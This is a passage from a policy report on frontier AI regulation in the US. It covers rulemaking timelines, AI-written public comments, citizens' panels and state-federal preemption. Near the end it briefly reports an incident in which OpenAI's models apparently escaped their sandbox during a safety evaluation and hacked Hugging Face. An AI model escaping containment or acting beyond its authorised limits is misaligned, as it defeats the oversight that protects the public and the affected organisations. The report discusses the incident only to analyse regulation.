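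People or companies that the rule harms can then sue, and a court can overturn the rule if the agency ignored an important problem. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan that originally covered 23 states. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and the Court thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not answered them adequately.

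Comments seem to change rules. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to trace what happened to them. Agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. When an agency added a provision to a final rule, 26 percent of the comments matched to it had supplied some of its wording. These figures are approximate, since about a fifth of the labels for borrowed wording failed a manual check. Similar wording also doesn't prove that a comment caused the change.

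An agency may also answer a comment without being persuaded by it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often cite comments to protect a rule in court.

### Can the regulator write three sets of rules in 180 days?

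The three sets of rules would cover safety frameworks, the licensing of outside verifiers, and which modifications to a model or framework need a new disclosure. If the president signed the Act on March 1, 2027, all three would be due on August 28.

Few agencies work that fast. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) tracked 16 rules from the start of agency work to final publication, which took just over four years on average. The four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission averaged just over one year, but they did not need White House review. GAO cautions that its sample does not represent all rules.

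The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a more favourable figure, a median of 401 days from initial notice to final publication, but this excludes the time spent writing the proposal. Even if the AI regulator had a proposal ready the day the Act passed, a rule that took the median time would be more than seven months late.

White House review alone could take up the whole 180 days. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews significant rules for the president, looks at a rule before it is proposed and again before it is made final, and generally has up to 90 days each time. The office can work faster if the White House wants the rule.

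The regulator could try to skip the proposal by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. Agencies can do this when they have "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts generally don't accept a tight deadline as good cause on its own. Agencies also often fail to finalize interim rules. GAO examined 116 major ones issued between January 2013 and January 2025 and found that agencies never followed 64 of them with a final rule. In those cases the public could comment, but the agency didn't respond in a final rule.

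A more realistic calendar would look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The president signs the Act; within weeks, an acting head publishes questions and a working draft |
| June 1 | The regulator proposes rules on frameworks and modifications, after a shortened White House review |
| August 2 | Comments on those rules close |
| August 16 | The regulator proposes rules on licensing verifiers |
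| August 28 | The legal deadline passes; the regulator publishes a progress report with new dates |
| October 15 | Comments on licensing close |
| December 1 | The regulator issues final rules on frameworks and modifications |
| January 30, 2028 | Those rules take effect, if they are major |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers' safety frameworks are due |
| April 3, 2028 | The regulator issues final rules on licensing |

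Even this schedule is ambitious, because it allows six months from proposal to final rule on frameworks, about as long as the fastest rule in GAO's 2009 sample took. The framework rules come first because companies have to publish their frameworks by March 2028 whether or not the rules are ready. Putting them first delays licensing by about seven months, which could push the first verifier's report from mid-2029 into early 2030.

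A rule issued after its deadline is normally still valid, though someone could ask a court to set a schedule. Congress would do better to allow nine months for frameworks and thirteen for licensing. If it wants a rule in force sooner, it could authorize an interim one on modifications that expires after 18 months unless the regulator replaces it with a final rule.

### Who takes part

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not other groups. The rules came from a few labour and transport agencies and attracted little public attention, so a heavily publicized AI rule might turn out differently. Technical rules on licensing verifiers probably resemble those in the study more closely.

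Research on AI policy gives some reason to doubt that business influence simply reflects better evidence. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal AI dockets, including requests for information. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited far more legal sources than individual companies did.

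Citations are an imperfect measure of the evidence in a public comment, especially when the rules concern AI. A regulator may learn more from a developer's description of its own unpublished test results than from a professor's comment with 40 footnotes. But nobody outside the company can check those results, so the regulator should ask for the underlying data whenever a company relies on them.

Different groups also tell an agency different things. In Spangher and colleagues' data, 63 percent of industry's claims were mainly about economic costs and benefits and 67 percent of law firms' were about legal issues, while labour unions raised safety most often. Individuals' concerns were the most varied, and nearly one in ten of their comments was technical. A regulator that heard mostly from companies would learn much more about compliance costs than about how an AI-assisted attack affects a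 hospital.

### Fake comments and AI-written ones

The worst known abuse of public comment came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. *Fake Comments*, a 2021 report by the New York Attorney General's office, found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, many using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student who supported net neutrality used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under invented names. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew the firms they had hired were committing fraud.

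*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (Balla, Bull and colleagues, 2021) sensibly treats mass, computer-generated and fraudulent comments as separate problems. A campaign can send a million letters from real people who agree with what the letters say. Someone who struggles with written English can use AI to write an honest comment. An agency that deleted everything that looked like AI text would lose such comments and still miss a well-written forgery.

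Language models make mass comment campaigns easier to run. In June 2025 Southern California's air quality agency narrowly rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through an AI-powered campaign platform. When agency staff contacted a handful of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written, according to the Los Angeles Times. According to a report described in Accounting Today's *IRS blitzed with AI generated comments on proposed tax rules*, AI-written comments made it harder for the tax agency to spot duplicates, and the agency had no policy for handling them. By June 2026 some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that might be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

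Fake names do the most damage when officials count comments as votes, as the California board may have done. A regulator that looks for evidence has a different problem, because a model can produce hundreds of plausible technical objections that cite invented studies, and staff have to check each one before dismissing it. Asking commenters to attach or link to their sources would help. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, is meant to help agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments without discouraging mass commenting.

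AI could also help people comment for the first time, but *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) points out that it might instead widen the gap between them and experienced groups, which may use the tools better. The content of AI-written comments is another concern. Spangher and colleagues asked several models, the newest of them GPT-5, to comment on real proposals, and only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched a claim that a person had made. Five percent of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of people's claims. For most of the models, agreement was lowest with labour unions, even though some prompts told them to write as a union would. Newer models may do better, but a worker who asks for help with a comment could end up with a milder objection than they intended.

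Agencies use AI on comments too. Law professor Cary Coglianese said they had been doing this for years, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). Spangher and colleagues count at least seven agencies that report using AI for this. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool for it, and former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with such help, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

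The legal danger is that software overlooks a significant comment and the regulator never answers it. Software can group near-identical letters fairly safely, but letting it decide which comments matter is riskier. A person should read at least one comment from every group and a random sample of those the software marked as irrelevant. Zhu (2025) warns that using AI to remove or limit comments could threaten the legitimacy of rulemaking, even when the aim is to block spam. The regulator should therefore keep every comment in the docket and disclose which tools it used.

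### Other ways to gather views

An agency can use a request for information to ask the public questions before it decides what to propose. This helps it find problems and experts early, but is a poor way to hold officials to account. In February 2025 the White House asked what should go into its AI Action Plan and received about 10,000 responses. The plan came out that July with more than 90 recommended actions, but officials did not have to explain which responses had influenced it.

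Some research suggests that an early round of questions slows a rule down. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without one. But Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that agencies may use advance notices mainly for difficult rules. A three-week request for comment while staff are already drafting should add little delay.

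Publishing a discussion draft gets more precise comments, because people can object to actual wording. NIST released two full drafts of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2022 before publishing the final version in January 2023. Legislators can publish drafts too, as Obernolte and Trahan did in June 2026.

In a negotiated rulemaking, an agency brings representatives of the affected groups together to agree on a proposal, which then goes out for public comment as usual. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found that the process had neither saved time nor prevented lawsuits, the benefits its supporters had hoped for. It also suits frontier AI badly, because the people who might suffer from a catastrophe would be harder to represent in the negotiations than a handful of developers.

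Advisory committees meet over several years, so their members can learn a subject and follow up on earlier advice. Federal law requires them to open their meetings to the public, and they end after two years unless the government renews them, according to The Fulcrum. In February 2025 President Trump ordered cuts to advisory committees, and the government's ocean and weather agency closed several that no law required, Saving Seafood (2025) reported.

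The National AI Advisory Committee has a stronger legal basis because a 2020 law requires it. Its members come from universities, nonprofits and companies, and it advises the president on subjects including accountability and legal rights, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On January 28, 2025, the committee approved a draft report with ten priorities for Trump's second term, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*. In July 2026 the committee still formally existed, but there was little sign of activity. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no upcoming meetings and directed readers to email for the members' names.

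Trump has meanwhile taken advice from people he chose. His science and technology council includes the heads of Nvidia and Meta, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. In October 2026 he also set up an AI task force that is supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as companies, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force reports to him and his chief of staff. Requiring an advisory committee to exist is evidently not enough, so a law creating one on frontier AI should also specify how often it meets, who fills vacant seats and when the regulator has to reply.

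### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU AI Act states developers' duties in fairly broad terms. A code of practice for general-purpose models adds detail, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's AI Office organized the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, joined the opening session on September 30, 2024. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text.

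The chairs published three drafts before the final version:

- **November 14, 2024.** The first draft came out, with two weeks for comments.
- **December 19, 2024.** Participants had until January 15 to comment on the second draft, with Christmas in between.
- **March 11, 2025.** Comments on the third draft were due by March 30.
- **July 10, 2025.** The final code appeared, more than two months after its legal deadline and about three weeks before the developers' duties began.

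Publishing successive drafts let participants see how the text was changing and object again. But two or three weeks is very little time for a small charity, which lacks the staff of a large developer, to read a technical document, get advice and reply.

Developers also had better access to the people writing the code. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that model providers had received dedicated workshops with the chairs. Other participants were mostly limited to written comments and large online meetings, where they could vote on which questions the chairs should answer. Civil society groups also objected that the third draft made assessing many risks to fundamental rights optional.

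Meeting developers separately made sense because only they could explain how they test their models and which requirements would be unworkable. But the chairs could have offered similar sessions to critics and published a detailed record of each one. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether the chairs dropped a requirement because a company showed it was impractical or because the company disliked it. The meetings also didn't persuade every company to sign the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it.

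Drafting the voluntary code took more than nine months from the opening session, even though it needed no White House review and no formal answer to each significant comment. The timetable is a useful warning to Congress that rules requiring these steps could take longer.

### A procedure for the first AI rules

The regulator should start with a short request for information and a working draft, even if parts of the draft are blank. The formal proposal should then include the full text, the evidence for each requirement, the alternatives staff rejected, and a worked example of what the rule would mean for a large developer and a small one. Specific questions get better answers, so asking "How many tests in the past year needed a live internet connection, and why?" is more useful than asking for views on containment.

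Staff should spend the comment period looking for people who are unlikely to write in. For a rule on hacking tests, these would include hospital security teams, electricity companies, independent researchers, developers of open models and employees who run the tests. A phone call is enough if staff record it in the docket, as they should every meeting with a company. Even with this outreach, comments don't show what the public as a whole would want, because commenters choose themselves. A citizens' assembly or deliberative poll is better for finding that out.

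Some of the best evidence will be secret or dangerous to publish. The U.S. House of Representatives text provides for secure submission of verifiers' reports, but not of comments on a proposed rule. The regulator needs a separate secure channel for comments that contain such evidence, and staff should check technical attachments before posting them, in case one explains how to get past a model's safeguards. A company that wants to keep its evidence confidential should have to supply a public summary and give a reason for each omission.

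The regulator also shouldn't base a requirement entirely on evidence the public can't see, because a court may find that the public had no fair chance to respond. If a classified test shows that a safeguard fails, CAISI could try to reproduce the failure with harmless material and publish the result. If that is impossible, independent experts with security clearances could review the evidence and say publicly whether it supports the rule.

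With the final rule, the regulator should publish a marked-up copy of the proposal and a record of what changed. For an imaginary rule on hacking tests, part of the record might read:

| Proposal | Evidence from comments | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access during any hacking test | A security firm's results showed that isolated tests missed attacks on live services | Tests may reach a short list of approved services, and a supervisor must be able to cut the connection |
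| Developers keep test logs for one year | Investigators had needed older logs to trace a break-in | Developers keep logs for three years |
| A named employee supervises each test | Several companies objected to the cost but gave no figures | No change |

Each entry should link to the comments it addresses, including those the regulator rejected. A company that had asked for a weaker rule could then see what evidence it would need next time, and a critic could check whether the regulator had made a change without evidence.

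## Using panels of ordinary citizens

Regulators learn from public comment what companies, experts and campaigners think of a rule, but most people never comment. An opinion poll reaches a cross-section of the public, but people answer it in seconds and often know little about the subject. The September poll in which most Americans said AI was developing too fast could not show what they would give up to slow it down. A panel drawn by lot is meant to give a few dozen or a few hundred people time to study a question before they answer it.

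### How a panel works

Organizers invite thousands of people at random, then use stratified selection to choose a group of volunteers that resembles the population in age, sex, education, region and sometimes political views. Members get a briefing on the arguments for each option, question experts who disagree with one another, and talk in small groups with a facilitator.

In a citizens' assembly, members usually meet for several days and write recommendations together. In a deliberative poll, which is often shorter, they answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussions, so the organizers can measure how opinions changed. A poll works well when the options are already clear. An assembly can produce new options, though some members may go along with the group.

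A lottery reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, because people can turn down the invitation. The Swiss university EPFL measured this when it organized an assembly in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 44 percent of survey respondents had a university-level education, compared with 49 percent of those willing to give up four days. People on the political right were less likely to volunteer. The stratified draw brought the university-educated share down to 38 percent, but people on the right remained slightly under-represented.

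### What happened after panels on AI

Taiwan's online assembly of March 2024 is the case most obviously linked to a law. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has said the government texted 200,000 random numbers about scam advertisements that used deepfakes, then chose 447 people "statistically the same as the wider polity". The ministry's figures don't support that description. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that 88 percent of participants had a college education or more. About 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organizers had aimed for 54 percent.

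The participants spent an afternoon discussing how large platforms should use AI to keep information trustworthy, and whether companies or the government should be responsible. Afterwards, support for making platforms disclose their algorithms had fallen by 27.5 percentage points, to 55.6 percent. Support for suspending AI systems that broke the standards fell by 6.9 points but was still 83.5 percent. The number of participants who thought AI was good for daily life rose, as did the number who thought it was bad.

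The cabinet approved an anti-fraud package in May (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024), and the legislature passed it in July. Advertisements must now disclose deepfakes. The government can fine a large platform up to NT$25 million (about $780,000) for failing to remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of being notified (Taipei Times, 2024). But the ministry's report describes the bill only as in line with public expectations. Support for heavy fines was about 90 percent before the discussions began, so the assembly probably did more to help the government defend the law than to shape it.

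The Belgian government convened a panel in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. It sent out 16,200 invitations and chose 60 people, who met over three weekends and received €320 each. The organizers asked for a broad vision of how AI should develop in Europe rather than specific recommendations, which they thought would soon be out of date. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), found that members' trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their belief that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The members asked decision makers to follow up on their work. The organizers shared the conclusions with EU institutions, but no particular policy is known to have come from them.

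Technology companies have sponsored larger exercises with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a 2023 poll on chatbots for Meta. Most accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to one, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a poll of 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of agents handling medical or financial tasks, but more open to them if a person had to approve the final step.

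Meta summarized these findings in *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) without naming any product it had changed. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that other companies have also done little with public input. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from about 1,000 Americans and found it less biased in some areas. But a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts, wrote the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

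American governments have barely used the method for AI. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab polled 202 people nationally and 52 in Colorado about the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which concerns automated decisions in areas such as housing and health care. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the researchers also surveyed control groups who did not deliberate, which helps separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news. In spring 2026, 29 residents of Snohomish County in Washington State spent about 40 hours writing recommendations on how the county administration should use AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Neither exercise dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models.

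### Expertise, steering and influence

Critics doubt that ordinary people can learn enough about AI in a few days. In Taiwan, participants' average score on a knowledge quiz rose by only half a question. One Belgian member abstained from a vote because he felt unable to contribute much to the debate. Members can question experts, and many policy choices depend more on values than on technical knowledge, but this evidence is still a good reason to give a panel narrow questions and plenty of time.

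Steering by the organizers is harder to rule out. Perle Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the Belgian panel and argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it mainly built support for existing policy. Most of the experts came from universities, consulting and business, and critics from trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. A moderator cut off a participant who asked about Israel's military use of AI. The organizers also changed the experts for the last weekend because they thought members had become too negative about AI. The rise in trust is therefore hard to interpret, since it may reflect who spoke to the members as much as what the members learned.

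Petit and Oleart offer a critical reading of two panels, but the panel members did not simply repeat what the industry wanted, since they called AI monopolies a danger to democracy and suggested that a robot tax might pay for retraining. A panel can limit steering by having opponents check the briefing and by letting members call their own witnesses. Academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the balance of the materials for the 2025 poll on AI agents. Publishing the full list of invited experts, with their funding and any late changes, would let outsiders judge for themselves.

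Limited data suggest that governments often follow the recommendations of citizens' panels. In 2020 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a review of nearly 300 deliberative panels, but it had information on what happened to the recommendations in only 55 cases. In 76 percent of those, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11 percent, none. The true record is probably worse, because organizers are more likely to keep track of successes. Many of the panels were also local and dealt with less contentious matters than whether to stop a company from training a model.

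The results vary widely, even on national questions. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion. The government put the main question to a referendum the following year, and voters agreed. France's climate convention depended on President Emmanuel Macron's promise to pass on its proposals "without filter", but he rejected some and weakened others. In 2021 the convention's 150 members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

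Panels are also slow. The French convention met over about nine months and cost more than €5 million. Landemore proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. Online discussions and then citizens' assemblies would revise it. Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models may distort what people tell them. The companies that own the chatbots would also have an interest in the result. A permanent panel is a better way for a regulator to save time, because the regulator doesn't have to recruit people for each new question.

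### Which questions to ask

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would weigh a model's catastrophic risk against its benefits. Experts can estimate that risk, and a panel of citizens could say what chance of mass death, if any, it would accept in exchange for faster medical research. The regulator could use the panel's answer when it writes rules for verifiers.

| Ask the panel | Ask experts |
|---|---|
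| How much risk is acceptable for a given benefit? | How likely is this model to help someone make a weapon? |
| Who should be able to order a pause, and on what evidence? | Does this hacking test measure what it claims to? |
| How much should officials tell the public after an incident? | What caused the incident? |
| Did officials use their emergency powers fairly? | Which system must they shut off to contain an attack? |

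The EA Forum post *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* similarly recommends that citizens set limits on emergency powers in advance and review afterwards how officials used them, because an assembly is too slow to respond during an incident and may not be able to see sensitive technical information.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang argue that rivals would be more willing to slow down if they trusted one another to do the same, and that this trust requires both technical verification and a witness all sides find credible. Citizens could judge whether a slowdown was worth the delay in new medicines or the loss of a lead over China, but inspectors would still have to check whether a company had secretly continued training during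 a pause.

### A standing panel of 100 people

German-speaking Belgium, a region of roughly 80,000 people, has had a permanent system of citizen panels since 2019. A council of 24 residents drawn by lot chooses topics and calls separate assemblies of 25 to 50 people to study them. Council members serve for 18 months, and a third leave every six months. The regional parliament must discuss the recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them.

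*Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, includes the example of Paris, which has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents since 2021. The assembly drafted a measure on homelessness that the city council adopted in 2024. Both the assembly and the council deal with local matters. In *Democracy in Practice*, Lukensmeyer (2026) examines similar experiments in American communities and leaves open whether they can work at national level. Congress should therefore treat a national panel as a trial.

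The panel would need its own section in the regulator's statute. Otherwise, a president could close it as easily as an advisory committee that no law requires. GAO could run the lottery, since the president cannot dismiss its head. In Switzerland, about 2.5 percent of the people invited were willing to take part, so 40,000 letters to random addresses might produce 1,000 volunteers. GAO would then draw 100 of them to match the adult population in region, age, sex, education, income and attitude to AI. Officials, lobbyists and anyone who worked for or owned shares in a frontier developer would be ineligible.

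Members would serve for 18 months, with about a third replaced every six months, as in German-speaking Belgium. Newcomers would therefore always join people who knew how the panel worked. The short terms would also give companies little time to win over individual members. The panel would meet for four weekends a year and consider two main questions. The regulator would set one, perhaps how much evidence should justify a 90-day stop order. The members would choose the other, so that the regulator could not keep embarrassing subjects off the agenda.

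A rough yearly budget might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pay for 100 members at $250 a day for eight days | $200,000 |
| Travel, hotels and meals at $1,000 per member per weekend | $400,000 |
| Letters, phone calls and the lottery | $100,000 |
| Facilitators, interpreters and child care | $300,000 |
| Six permanent staff | $1,200,000 |
| Outside evaluation, including a control group | $300,000 |
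| Total | $2,500,000 |

That is a quarter of CAISI's current budget. Spending that much would be hard to justify while the government is short of people to test models. It would be easier to justify if Congress provided the $100 million a year in the draft Great American AI Act.

The regulator would have 60 days to answer each recommendation in public. It would have to accept, change or reject the proposal, give reasons, and set a date for any action it agreed to take. Six months later, the regulator's head would appear before the panel to account for progress, and the relevant congressional committees would get a copy of the exchange. The statute should let any panel member sue if the regulator fails to reply. If the regulator accepted a recommendation that needed a binding rule, the rule would still have to go through notice and comment.

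The outside evaluator should look for signs that the panel has become decorative:

- The regulator asks its question after it has already made the decision.
- Officials say the recommendations will "inform" their work but cannot point to anything they changed. The European Commission used this language about 23 recommendations on democracy from a citizens' panel, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, so it will need to show later what came of them.
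- Over two years, the regulator accepts only proposals it was already planning to carry out.
- Staff replace critical witnesses or rewrite the members' conclusions.
- More members drop out, or far fewer people accept the invitation than in the first year.

Any one of these signs might have an innocent explanation, but if several persist for two years, Congress should either give the panel stronger rights, such as a guaranteed hearing before a committee, or close it and spend the money on testing.

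## Dividing authority between the states and the federal government

A national regulator needs a federal statute, but California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier AI laws since September 2025 without waiting for one. Congress now has to decide whether a federal law should replace those laws, build on them or suspend them.

### Ceilings, floors and freezes

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also write a preemption clause that displaces state laws on a whole subject. The AI bills have used three kinds:

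- **A ceiling** stops states from demanding more than the federal rule does. A draft House bill on food safety has a strict version, which would displace any state requirement "not identical to" the federal one. According to Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026), that could include tighter state limits on PFAS chemicals in packaging.
- **A floor** displaces only weaker state rules.
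- **A freeze** suspends state laws for a set number of years, with or without federal rules to take their place.

Suppose a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. If that law were a ceiling, a state could not require a report within 24 hours. If it were a floor, a state could require that, but could not allow 15 days. If Congress instead froze state rules without setting a federal one, developers would not have to report incidents at all.

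### What the three states require

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Large frontier developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Safety framework | Required above $500 million in revenue | Required | Required |
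| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law also lets employees sue a company that punishes them for reporting catastrophic risks. New York assigns oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and its fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

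KPMG (2026) suggests the laws could become a "de facto" national standard because they are so similar. Other states have had more trouble passing similar laws. Utah's HB 286 would have imposed similar duties, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there calling it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill doesn't seem to have hurt its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, with voters, since he later beat a sitting state senator by 39 points in the Republican primary.

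### California's first year

SB 53 lets each company write its own safety plan and then requires the company to follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as a way to collect evidence about AI risks before deciding on stricter rules. Before the law took effect, a Stanford group found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025).

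In early 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official system for reporting AI incidents, and companies had to use contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The public still doesn't know how many incidents companies have reported, because the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law and the office won't publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. Even then, a low total could mean either that little went wrong or that the law defines an incident too narrowly.

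The July break-in at Hugging Face suggests that SB 53, California's AI safety law, defines reportable incidents too narrowly. California said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The FRONTIER Act would not require an injury.

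Enforcement of SB 53 has also been limited. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety plan (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, but no penalty is known to have followed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that, without audits, the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions to find violations.

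California relied on older law when it sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified. If Bonta wins, a general law will have covered conduct that the specialized one missed, which is a good reason for Congress to leave general state laws alone.

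California is already planning to change its approach. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed a law setting up a framework for independent verification organizations. In November his administration recommended state-set standards, mandatory outside testing, and a power to limit recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the proposal, state officials could also order an immediate shutdown, which a company could ask a court to suspend. The recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom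 leaves office in January, so their fate depends largely on his successor.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

The broadest attempt to block state AI laws came in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

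The White House then tried to act without Congress, through the litigation task force in the December 2025 executive order. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law on automated decisions. Colorado replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC seems right that an agency can't give itself that power by announcing it, but Colorado's decision to weaken its law suggests that a lawsuit can change state policy without a judgment.

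The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 paired federal rules with a three-year suspension of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, meaning what a developer does before deployment. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish that from preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois's law would survive.

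A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court. That fear was reasonable, because the line between developing a model and using it is hard to draw. If a state banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a company could argue that the ban regulated development because complying would require retraining the model.

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 has a narrower clause with no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set terms for the AI they buy. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at the three state frontier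 laws. But those laws already exist, and a court might read "new" as excluding them, so the drafter should either name them in the clause or delete "new".

The clause also doesn't mention stopping a model, and the act's limits on who can issue an emergency order apply only to federal officials. California's proposed shutdown power might therefore survive, unless a court found that it interfered with the federal scheme.

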